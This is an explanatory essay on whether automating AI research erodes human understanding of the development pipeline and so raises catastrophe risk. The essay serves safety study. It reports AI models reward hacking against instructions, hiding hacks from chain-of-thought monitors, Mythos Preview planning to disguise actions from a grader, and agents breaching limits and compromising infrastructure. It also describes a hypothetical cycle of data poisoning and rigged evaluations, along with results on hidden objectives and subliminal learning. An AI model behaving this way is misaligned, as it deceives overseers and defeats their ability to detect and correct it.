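# Does losing human understanding of AI development raise the risk of catastrophe?

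## How AI came to build AI, and what people no longer understand

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering work of developing AI. For most of the field's history, people wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. During 2025 and 2026, the leading AI companies passed much of that work to agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a code editor. The end point of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. No company has reached that point. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Some of the people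 who work with the agents say they no longer follow what the agents do. Whether that makes a catastrophe more likely depends on what people no longer understand, and on whether anything else can do what their understanding did.

### From data to release

A company builds a large AI model in stages. First it gathers data, mostly text and code, and filters out low-quality material. In pretraining, a program feeds this data to the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and automatic checks, a human rater or another model scores each attempt. Training then shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers call the score the reward signal. It matters because the model learns to do what earns a high score, which may not be what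 anyone wanted. Staff then test what the model can do and whether it behaves safely, and somebody decides whether to release it, inside the company or to the public. These stages, together with the training code and the many small experiments behind each choice, make up the development pipeline. Each pass through the pipeline produces a new generation of models, which now helps to build the next.

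AI agents work at nearly every stage of AI development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes agents writing research code, generating and filtering pretraining data, supplying the reward signal, building tests for new models and summarising the results.

Model understanding means knowing how a model's finished weights produce its behaviour, while process understanding means knowing how the model was made and why its makers made each choice along the way. Suppose a model keeps reporting that it has finished work it never did. Someone with model understanding could identify the part of the network that produces the false reports, and someone with process understanding could explain that in March an agent rewrote the scoring code to give credit for the word "done" without checking the work.

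Nobody has much model understanding, and nobody had much before agents arrived. People used to gain process understanding by doing the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations in which research staff would have to explain the design, the code and the process in depth, but not the root causes of a model's behaviour, since that would exceed what the industry knows. Automation mainly threatens process understanding, which is what these examinations would test.

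### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. Even for production code, 80% is probably low, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the rest includes code that other software generated automatically. By November 2026, Claude's share of merged code had passed 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

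The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But for process understanding, volume matters more than productivity, because the same person is now responsible for eight times as many lines, whatever their quality.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, measures who directs the work, which a line count doesn't show. It reports that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February. This is the most widely repeated figure in this debate. "Leads" comes from a six-level scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "leads", one level below full autonomy, Claude completes most of a task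 end to end from a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". At the level below that, "collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the pieces. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do everything the definition of "leads" requires without understanding the work.

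According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and agents had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. So Claude largely produced the headline number for how far it has taken over. The number may well be right, but it is a rating, which is less objective than a line count.

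OpenAI measures how long its AI agents run. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time had been below human time. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure, at eight hours per workday, to 24.8 hours of agent runtime per human day, including agents that run in parallel and agents that other agents start. Because the ratio measures activity, an agent that spends an afternoon making no progress adds as much to it as one that spends the afternoon solving the problem.

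Agents still get stuck. Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI's November results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and did well on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). In OpenAI's earlier data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

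Outsiders can check little of this. The evaluation group METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic to write its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

### What people still decide

OpenAI reported in September that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. In November, Pistillo and colleagues found that chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the decisions that would be hardest to undo. OpenAI used these powers in July 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure,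 it shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

Still, a person can hold a decision without understanding what they are deciding on. Somebody who approves a training run on the strength of an agent's summary has full authority over the run and perhaps very little grasp of it. The human part of the work is also getting smaller. Anthropic describes an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from how well the weak supervisor does alone to how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, in 800 hours of combined agent time and for about $18,000 of computing. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents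 designed every experiment. (The method then failed to carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which is worth remembering when a high score is the only thing anyone has looked at.)

People keep their clearest advantage over AI in judging what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour. It showed models each session up to that point and had a separate Claude compare the model's next step with the human's. The best model of April 2026 won 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

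### What insiders say about their own understanding

The companies publish figures on volume, autonomy, success and intervention. Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of these figures measures whether the staff understand what they are building. The evidence on that is therefore mostly testimony.

In a personal statement on AI risk, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Selsam added that they depend on the models "even to perceive the world", and that Selsam barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's GPT-6 model, to read what the first copy produced. According to roon, this change is recent, and a generation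 or so earlier "people were reading the code".

One Anthropic employee had gone about five months without writing any code. Another described feeling superfluous on days when everything works, and then, on days when everything breaks, thinking "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The second experience is more worrying, because nothing on the good days had prompted the employee to find out how much understanding they had lost.

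These are only a handful of people, and those who feel uneasy are the most likely to write about it. Anthropic also chose which of its employees' remarks to publish, and notes that they are individual views. Some firmer evidence supports them. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line, though better code would also attract fewer comments. However, many at Anthropic think Claude's code is now about as easy for another engineer to understand and build on as human code. If so, people could regain understanding by reading the code, but they look at only a tiny share of what the agents do.

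For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. In their abstract, they report that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart in the same study, count 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Both counts are majorities, but neither is very firm, because the interviewers had Claude sort the transcripts into the chart's categories and one author alone worked out the themes.

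In 18 of the 25 interviews, researchers worried that automation would amplify every other AI risk. In 17, they raised what Field and colleagues call adaptation lag, the fear that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control it. This category is close to the present question, but it also includes concerns about slow regulators and institutions, so 17 is not a count of researchers who feared that people would stop understanding how AI is built. In 16 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, and two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, some found through papers on self-improvement and others through recommendations, and 25 accepted, so the sample leans towards people with an interest in the subject. All 25 spoke before Claude "led" even 1% of Anthropic's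 research, so they were forecasting, whereas Selsam and roon describe their daily work.

### The argument in five premises

"Catastrophic" here means harm on the scale of a whole society or worse: very large numbers of deaths, or a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term excludes botched releases and the 2026 incidents in which agents at the leading companies got past their limits, some of them hacking outside organisations. Pistillo and colleagues class those incidents as "bounded" loss of control, which can do great damage but people can still contain.

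Many of the flaws that might lead there would be accidents, as when an agent misreads a request, or a person leaves out some context and the agent competently builds the wrong thing. Deliberate sabotage would require a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and more specifically a scheming one, which pursues a hidden aim covertly and strategically. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which an agent poisons the training data or the reward signal so that its more capable successor shares its aims, and rigs the evaluations that might have exposed this. The successor can then do the same. They offer this as a scenario and label their diagram of it illustrative. Some deception falls between accident and scheming. A model that fakes a passing test to earn its reward, for example, deceives its developers without any long-term plan. The difference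 affects which defences work. Broad testing will find many accidental flaws because nobody has hidden them, but it is more likely to miss sabotage, since a saboteur would put the flaw where it expects nobody to test.

With those terms fixed, the argument that lost understanding raises the risk of catastrophe runs as follows:

1. People understand less and less of the development pipeline.
2. As a result, flaws in the pipeline go unnoticed that people would once have caught.
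3. Unnoticed flaws persist from one generation of models to the next, or grow.
4. The substitutes for understanding (testing, proof, AI checkers, expertise spread over many people, going back to an earlier version) do not catch the flaws in time.
5. The systems are powerful enough for the result to be catastrophic.

Anthropic, which develops AI itself, acknowledges that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. Bodkin and colleagues add that a flaw in a trained model is expensive to remove, because the developer has to retrain the model, and that it may go undetected.

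Each step of this argument can be disputed. Nobody understood the trained models to begin with, so an opaque development process may add little to the danger. AI reviewers may notice more than people did, and Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Flaws may disappear over generations, since developers train and test each one afresh. Developers can use tests and proofs to check a product even if nobody knows how it was made. Large organisations have always built things that no single member understands. Companies can keep old weights and return to them if a new model goes wrong. Change may also be gradual enough for people to see trouble and adjust, as one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected.

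The argument concludes only that the risk rises, so its premises can together support that conclusion even if each is only partly true. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten serious flaws per generation get past the people who build a model, and testing catches 95% of them, leaving half a flaw on average. If the builders lose track of the process and twenty flaws get past them, the same tests leave one flaw on average, twice as many. But people also rely on their knowledge of the pipeline to design the tests. If they no longer know where to look and the tests catch only 90% of flaws, an average of two survive, four times the original number.

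## Whether an opaque development process adds risk when the trained model was already opaque

The simplest reply to this argument is that people are losing very little, because they hardly understood the models to begin with. If the danger comes from powerful systems that nobody understands, it existed before the agents did.

### "Grown more than designed"

OpenAI's chief scientist accepts the premise that trained models are already opaque. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. The resulting system is so complex that researchers can learn about small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do with brains, but can't describe the whole in a way anyone fully understands. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments, whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them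 and get harder to interpret as the models become more capable. So even people who understood the training process well could never predict a model in detail.

*Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), on a wiki run by the research group AI Impacts, argues that this ignorance is a source of existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. But they make AI systems by repeatedly modifying random systems towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the resulting mechanisms. Such systems are more likely to have unwanted consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.

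This argument would hold equally well if people had written the training code and made every other choice in the pipeline themselves, which seems to support the reply.

Grace and colleagues list two counterarguments, one of which is that developing technology without understanding it may not be so rare, since drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little knowledge of mechanisms. This is a fair point against the black-box argument, but it doesn't support the reply. A company that can't explain why its drug works still knows which compound is in the pill, how the factory made it, what dose each patient in the trial took and which patients fell ill. This understanding of the process is a large part of why people can use a drug safely without knowing its mechanism. A company that also didn't know what was in the pill would be in a much worse position.

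Their other counterargument is that the black-box argument shows that the risk is unusually high, but not how high. Similarly, it is fairly easy to show that an opaque development process adds some risk, but how much it adds depends on what people had been using their knowledge of the process for.

### What a developer can know about a model nobody can read

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written work for errors. This kind of oversight doesn't require understanding a model's weights. They warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the first-hand knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to find errors.

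The most basic facts about a model's development are what the training rewarded and under which settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a set of coding tasks and explicitly asked the models not to use them. During reinforcement learning the models learned to use the loopholes anyway. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developer didn't want. Two of the runs differed only in whether the model was penalized for drifting too far from the way it wrote before the training. The model cheated in both runs, but its written reasoning matched what it did only in the run without the penalty. Two runs are very few, and the researchers present the work as a small follow-up. Still, knowing about the penalty would give someone a reason to distrust the penalized model's reasoning, which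 they might not get from reading the reasoning alone.

People who know how a model was trained also know what to suspect. If its score depended on human approval, flattery is an obvious thing to test for, and if it depended on passing software tests, so is tampering with those tests. People now make such predictions mostly by informal argument. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), co-written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. It is not yet clear how well developers will be able to use the method to foresee trouble in production models. But if the method works, understanding the training process will become more valuable, because only someone who can find out what the pressures were can use it.

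Records of the development process can also help show which test results to trust. If questions from a safety test are in the training data, a model can pass from memory, and it may also get better at recognizing when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). A score from a contaminated test looks the same as a valid score, so the obvious place to check is the record of what went into the training data. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) considered both contaminated evaluation data and evidence from its training methods as part of its argument that the model had no consistent dangerous goals.

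To repair a fault properly, people need to know its cause. A developer that knows a bug in the scoring code produced the behaviour can fix the bug, retrain the model and check every other model that the same code scored. If the developer doesn't know the cause, it can train against the behaviour and hope that the model hasn't just learned to hide it.

Some dangers are present in the development process before they affect any model's weights. In its risk report on the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic examines six pathways from the model's actions to serious harm. Four of them involve research and development: doing deliberately poor safety research, undermining particular safety projects, putting back doors in code, and poisoning the training data of future models. A person who understood the code or the data would have a chance of catching these before the next model existed. Those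 who reply that little is being lost overlook this chance because they consider only how well people understand the finished model.

### Google's accidental penalty

A mistake that Google described in October 2026 shows how much can depend on one fact about a model's training. Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch bad intentions early. Pachocki explains that this can work because, if training rewards only the outcome and never grades the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep misaligned ideas out of its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, largely to avoid pressure to clean it up.

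*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the example of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes at some length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

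Over the course of the training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone judging by the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working nicely. Meanwhile, the features that tend to mark a hacked solution became 26% more common. At the start the model had kept silent about 11.2% of its reward hacks, and by the end it kept silent about 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. That is a fourfold increase in the kind of cheating that a monitor reading the reasoning would miss. (The model did still mention nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning had become worse evidence without becoming useless.)

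Google established the cause by comparing this existing run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. In the second run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. To make this comparison, somebody had to know the penalty's inputs in each run, which were part of the training set-up. The reasoning doesn't show what those inputs were, and nobody can yet determine them from the weights.

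The model's behaviour alone would have revealed part of the fault. An examiner who ignored the reasoning and checked the solutions could have noticed more cheating. But models can learn to cheat in reinforcement learning without any misdirected penalty, as they did in the British experiment, so more cheating wouldn't have pointed to this cause. A very careful examiner might have compared the solutions with the reasoning and noticed that they matched less and less. That requires a reliable way to recognise a hack without relying on the model's reasoning, which is easiest to find for simple tasks and hardest for the long, complicated ones where people most want to read the reasoning.

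Behavioural tests also cover only what people have thought to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### The same mistake at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has also had this problem. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed reasoning in Opus 4.6 in a much smaller number of training episodes, mostly near the end. Redwood Research argues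 that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the earlier error.

OpenAI has also graded its models' reasoning by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning, though the company couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused. The mistake doesn't always do visible damage, but OpenAI expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less informative, as happened in Google's run.

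These disclosures somewhat weaken the case that human understanding of the pipeline is a strong safeguard. Developers knew that they shouldn't grade the reasoning, but one of them did it across three models without noticing. Whatever its staff understood about the process didn't prevent the error or expose it quickly.

Knowing what had happened in training was more useful afterwards. It let Anthropic quantify how much of the reasoning the error had exposed and name the affected models, and it let OpenAI say that GPT-5.5 was not affected. A company without that knowledge would have to wonder whether training had taught each of its models to produce innocent-looking reasoning. Testing could reduce the doubt, as OpenAI's investigation did, but the company would have to start from scratch each time, without knowing which models to test first.

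An optimist about automation can fairly answer that agents may do this job better than people. Checking thousands of training configurations for one known mistake is dull work, and people have evidently been bad at it. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, chains of thought and other intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. Developers can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. On this view, people know less of the process themselves, but more of it is recorded, so anyone can reconstruct it when they need to.

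This is probably right for known kinds of mistakes, but it is less convincing for mistakes nobody has thought of, because someone still has to realise what to search the files for. The files are also a less independent source than they look. Much of what an agent leaves behind is its own account of what it was doing, and how reliable that account is depends on how its developer trained it. If a training error has taught agents to leave things out of their reasoning, the logs of the next development project will have the same omissions. To know how far to trust the records, people need to verify something about an earlier stage of the process in some other way.

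### Looking for a hidden objective

The evidence so far concerns errors that developers found in their own work. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much it helps to have information about a model's training when judging the finished model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their experiment, an auditing game. A red team deliberately trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. Blue teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) and analysis of the training data.

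Several teams identified the hidden objective and the specific biases it exploited. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

One failed team is weak evidence for a general rule, and a flaw that a red team trains in on purpose probably leaves clearer traces in the data than an accidental one would. But the result suggests that knowledge of the process can help even when the weights are opaque, since the model was just as opaque to the teams that succeeded as to any other outsider. The successful auditors hadn't built the model and had only some of its training data, which suggests that people don't need to understand the whole process. A company that keeps its data and lets competent people search it may be able to recover much of what its own staff no longer know.

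In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in which the auditor had no access to training data. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target in 13 configurations, each with a different set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

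With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings of raw text, which the target then continued outside the usual format of a conversation. So an auditor can find a fair number of hidden behaviours without any knowledge of the training, and a stronger auditor with more time would presumably find more. (Each run stopped after 25,000 tokens of the agent's own output, roughly the length of a long report.)

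The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. On models that had learned from documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs, however the researchers had trained them not to confess. On models that had learned from demonstrations, it helped only modestly, and the benefit largely disappeared with the tougher training against confessions. If an auditor finds nothing in a model that learned from documents, that is decent evidence that there is nothing to find, but the same result means very little for a model that learned from demonstrations. So even when an audit uses no training data, interpreting its result requires some knowledge of how the model learned its behaviour.

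An audit's success also depends on what the auditor looks for. One tool gave the agent transcripts from automated test scenarios, mostly about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. With these transcripts, the agent's overall success rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with chat alone. It recognised a habit of deferring to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs rather than 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 runs rather than 60. A developer that knew which behaviours the training was likely to encourage could choose scenarios that test for them.

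### Whether interpretability could make up the loss

Perhaps people could safely lose track of how models are made if they got much better at looking inside them. Interpretability research aims to make that possible, but *AuditBench* gives a sobering picture of how much interpretability tools helped an auditing agent in early 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can label. Steering vectors push that activity in a chosen direction, for instance towards honesty. With activation oracles, a second model describes the activity in plain language.

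On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, and steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. All the interpretability tools did worse than the best tools that only prompt the model and read its output. This was partly because the agent sometimes underused good evidence from a tool, couldn't pick it out from the noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A better agent might close some of that gap, so these results mainly reflect a particular combination of tools and auditor, rather than the limit of what anyone could learn from a model's internals.

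The developers themselves have had more encouraging results. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while Mythos Preview was overstepping its limits. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to disguise its actions from the grader but mentioned none of this in its written notes, so a monitor reading only the notes would have missed it. This kind of evidence would help someone trying to detect Google's silent reward hacks, and the tools obtained it from the model's weights and activations without needing the training history.

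So in some cases, interpretability can already help people detect that something is wrong with less understanding of the development process. If people could read all of a model's aims and habits directly from its weights, they would hardly need to know how the aims got there to decide whether to release it. Nobody is close to that. In September 2026, Pachocki described insight into small mechanisms without a grasp of the whole. Pachocki also thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise to new situations is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI.

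That last condition means automation could eventually restore some of the understanding it takes away. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about automated oversight tools, which could become cheaper or more effective than human overseers. If agents produced a real science of model internals, the gain might outweigh the loss of understanding of the development process. But that depends on future research. Meanwhile, Pachocki reports that OpenAI is progressively less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the existing ways to see how models reason. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

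Pachocki hopes to combine monitoring of the written reasoning with monitors that directly access a model's internal activity. That could help a great deal with silent cheating. People would still need to know something about the pipeline, because finding a concealment feature in a finished model doesn't identify the reward that encouraged it or the other models that reward shaped. A monitor of internal activity could also fail as Google's penalty did. If its results inadvertently influenced the reward, training would favour models whose internal activity the monitor didn't flag, whether or not they behaved any better. People would have to know what the reward contained to rule that out.

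## How undetected flaws could pass from one generation to the next

A training error does more harm if the model it affects is then used to help build other models. OpenAI has already had a flaw, though a trivial one, that outlasted the model it began in. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. A reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional writing style, caused this by accidentally favouring metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread them to other styles.

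In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the new model as a coding agent. They might not have noticed a slight tendency to overstate how well an experiment had gone, which would matter much more if the model were next used for research.

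### Routes from one model to the next

Flaws could pass from one model to the next most directly through training data. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, and mix it into the training data of later models. If the older model has a bad habit that nobody has noticed, the new one learns from thousands of examples that the older model produced. Models may also pick up habits from what people write online about earlier models, although later training probably weakens this effect.

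Models also grade each other's work. If a grader can't distinguish fabricated results from real ones, the model in training gets the same reward for fabricating a result as for running the experiment, and fabricating is usually easier. Over a long training run, the model would get better at producing the fabrications that this grader misses.

Flaws in training code don't have to pass through any model's weights. A bug stays in the codebase and affects every model that the company trains with it, as when Anthropic's technical error exposed the reasoning of three models to the reward function. Agents that build new code on top of the old may also come to depend on the bug, which makes it harder to remove. (Someone could even plant a flaw that copies itself into each new version of the software tools, an old worry about compilers.)

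A faulty evaluation lets existing flaws through. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested AI judges on models trained on generated data, and found that a judge favours a model if the data came from the judge itself, from a model related to the judge through training, or from another model in the judge's family. So a company that uses one generation of a model both to produce training data for the next and to evaluate it may get inflated results. This bias is also harder to detect than previously known biases of AI judges.

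The choice of research direction is the least visible way for flaws to pass between generations. If agents tend to propose experiments with quick, easy measurements, questions about long-term behaviour may go unstudied, and no test fails when an experiment is missing from the plan. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that an agent could steer a company towards the model architectures that are hardest for people to monitor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is concerned more generally that as AI systems contribute more of the research agenda, the way companies train models could change substantially, and people might have no good intuitions about what the change means.

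### Clark's compounding error

The best-known argument that small flaws compound is a calculation by Clark in *Automating AI Research*. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate, Clark writes, its accuracy drops to 95.12% after 50 generations and to about 61% after 500. These figures are 0.999 raised to the 50th and 500th powers. Clark picked 99.9% as an example, and the result is very sensitive to that choice. A technique that is 99% accurate would fall to about 60% after 50 generations.

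It is unclear what these percentages measure. They could be the chance that no generation has gone wrong yet, in which case there is a 39% chance of at least one failure within 500 generations. Or they could be the share of the intended behaviour that survives, with each generation losing 0.1% of what is left.

The calculation assumes that nobody ever corrects a failure. This makes the figures too pessimistic, because a developer that notices and repairs a failure in generation 30 doesn't carry it into generation 31. The calculation also assumes that every generation loses the same amount, which may be too optimistic, since more capable models may be harder to supervise. Finally, it assumes that the losses are independent. If one bug in shared code causes most of the failures, a long run without any failure becomes more likely, but when a failure does occur, it will affect many models at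 once.

### Letting flaws multiply and letting people remove them

A better calculation would include correction, and would let one flaw cause several others. Here is a simple one, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from any data:

f(n+1) = r(1 − d)f(n) + e

Here f(n) is the number of undetected flaws in generation n. Developers find and remove a share d of them before they affect the next model. Each remaining flaw produces r flaws in the next generation, and e is the number of entirely new flaws per generation. Suppose r is 1.2, e is 1, and the first model has no undetected flaws.

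| Share found and removed (d) | r(1 − d) | Flaws after 10 generations | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 2.5 | settles at 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 8.4 | 13.9 | settles at 25 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 14.5 | 45.8 | keeps growing |

If r(1 − d) is below 1, the count settles at e / (1 − r(1 − d)). If it is 1 or more, the count grows without limit. When r is 1.2, developers have to catch more than a sixth of the flaws to prevent this. Most of the disagreement about compounding is about whether r(1 − d) reaches 1.

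That disagreement matters less here than it seems to. If people who lose track of the pipeline go from catching half the flaws to catching a fifth, the number of flaws doesn't grow without limit, but it still ends up ten times as high. Losing understanding could make AI development much more dangerous even if flaws don't compound.

It would also be hard to know which row of the table a company is in. After ten generations, the number of undetected flaws is 8.4 in the case where it eventually levels off and 14.5 in the case where it grows forever, but nobody can count flaws that haven't been detected.

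An average value of d can also be misleading. Suppose developers always remove the obvious half of new flaws and never find the subtle half. They still remove half of the new flaws, as in the top row, but the subtle ones multiply by 1.2 each generation, and after ten generations there are about 13 of them. So a company could have an excellent record of fixing the flaws it finds while undetected ones accumulate.

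### Learning from numbers to like owls

The size of r is partly an empirical question, and researchers have started to measure it for training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they call subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "teacher", that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They had the teacher continue 30,000 number sequences, discarded any answer that wasn't in the right format, and trained a second copy, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The same thing happened, to varying degrees, with all ten animals and trees they tried.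 Numbers from a teacher with no such instruction had no comparable effect.

The researchers then tested whether misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier research had shown can make a model behave badly in general, and had the resulting misaligned model produce numbers. They removed any answer containing one of 34 numbers with nasty associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned responses to neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored" almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

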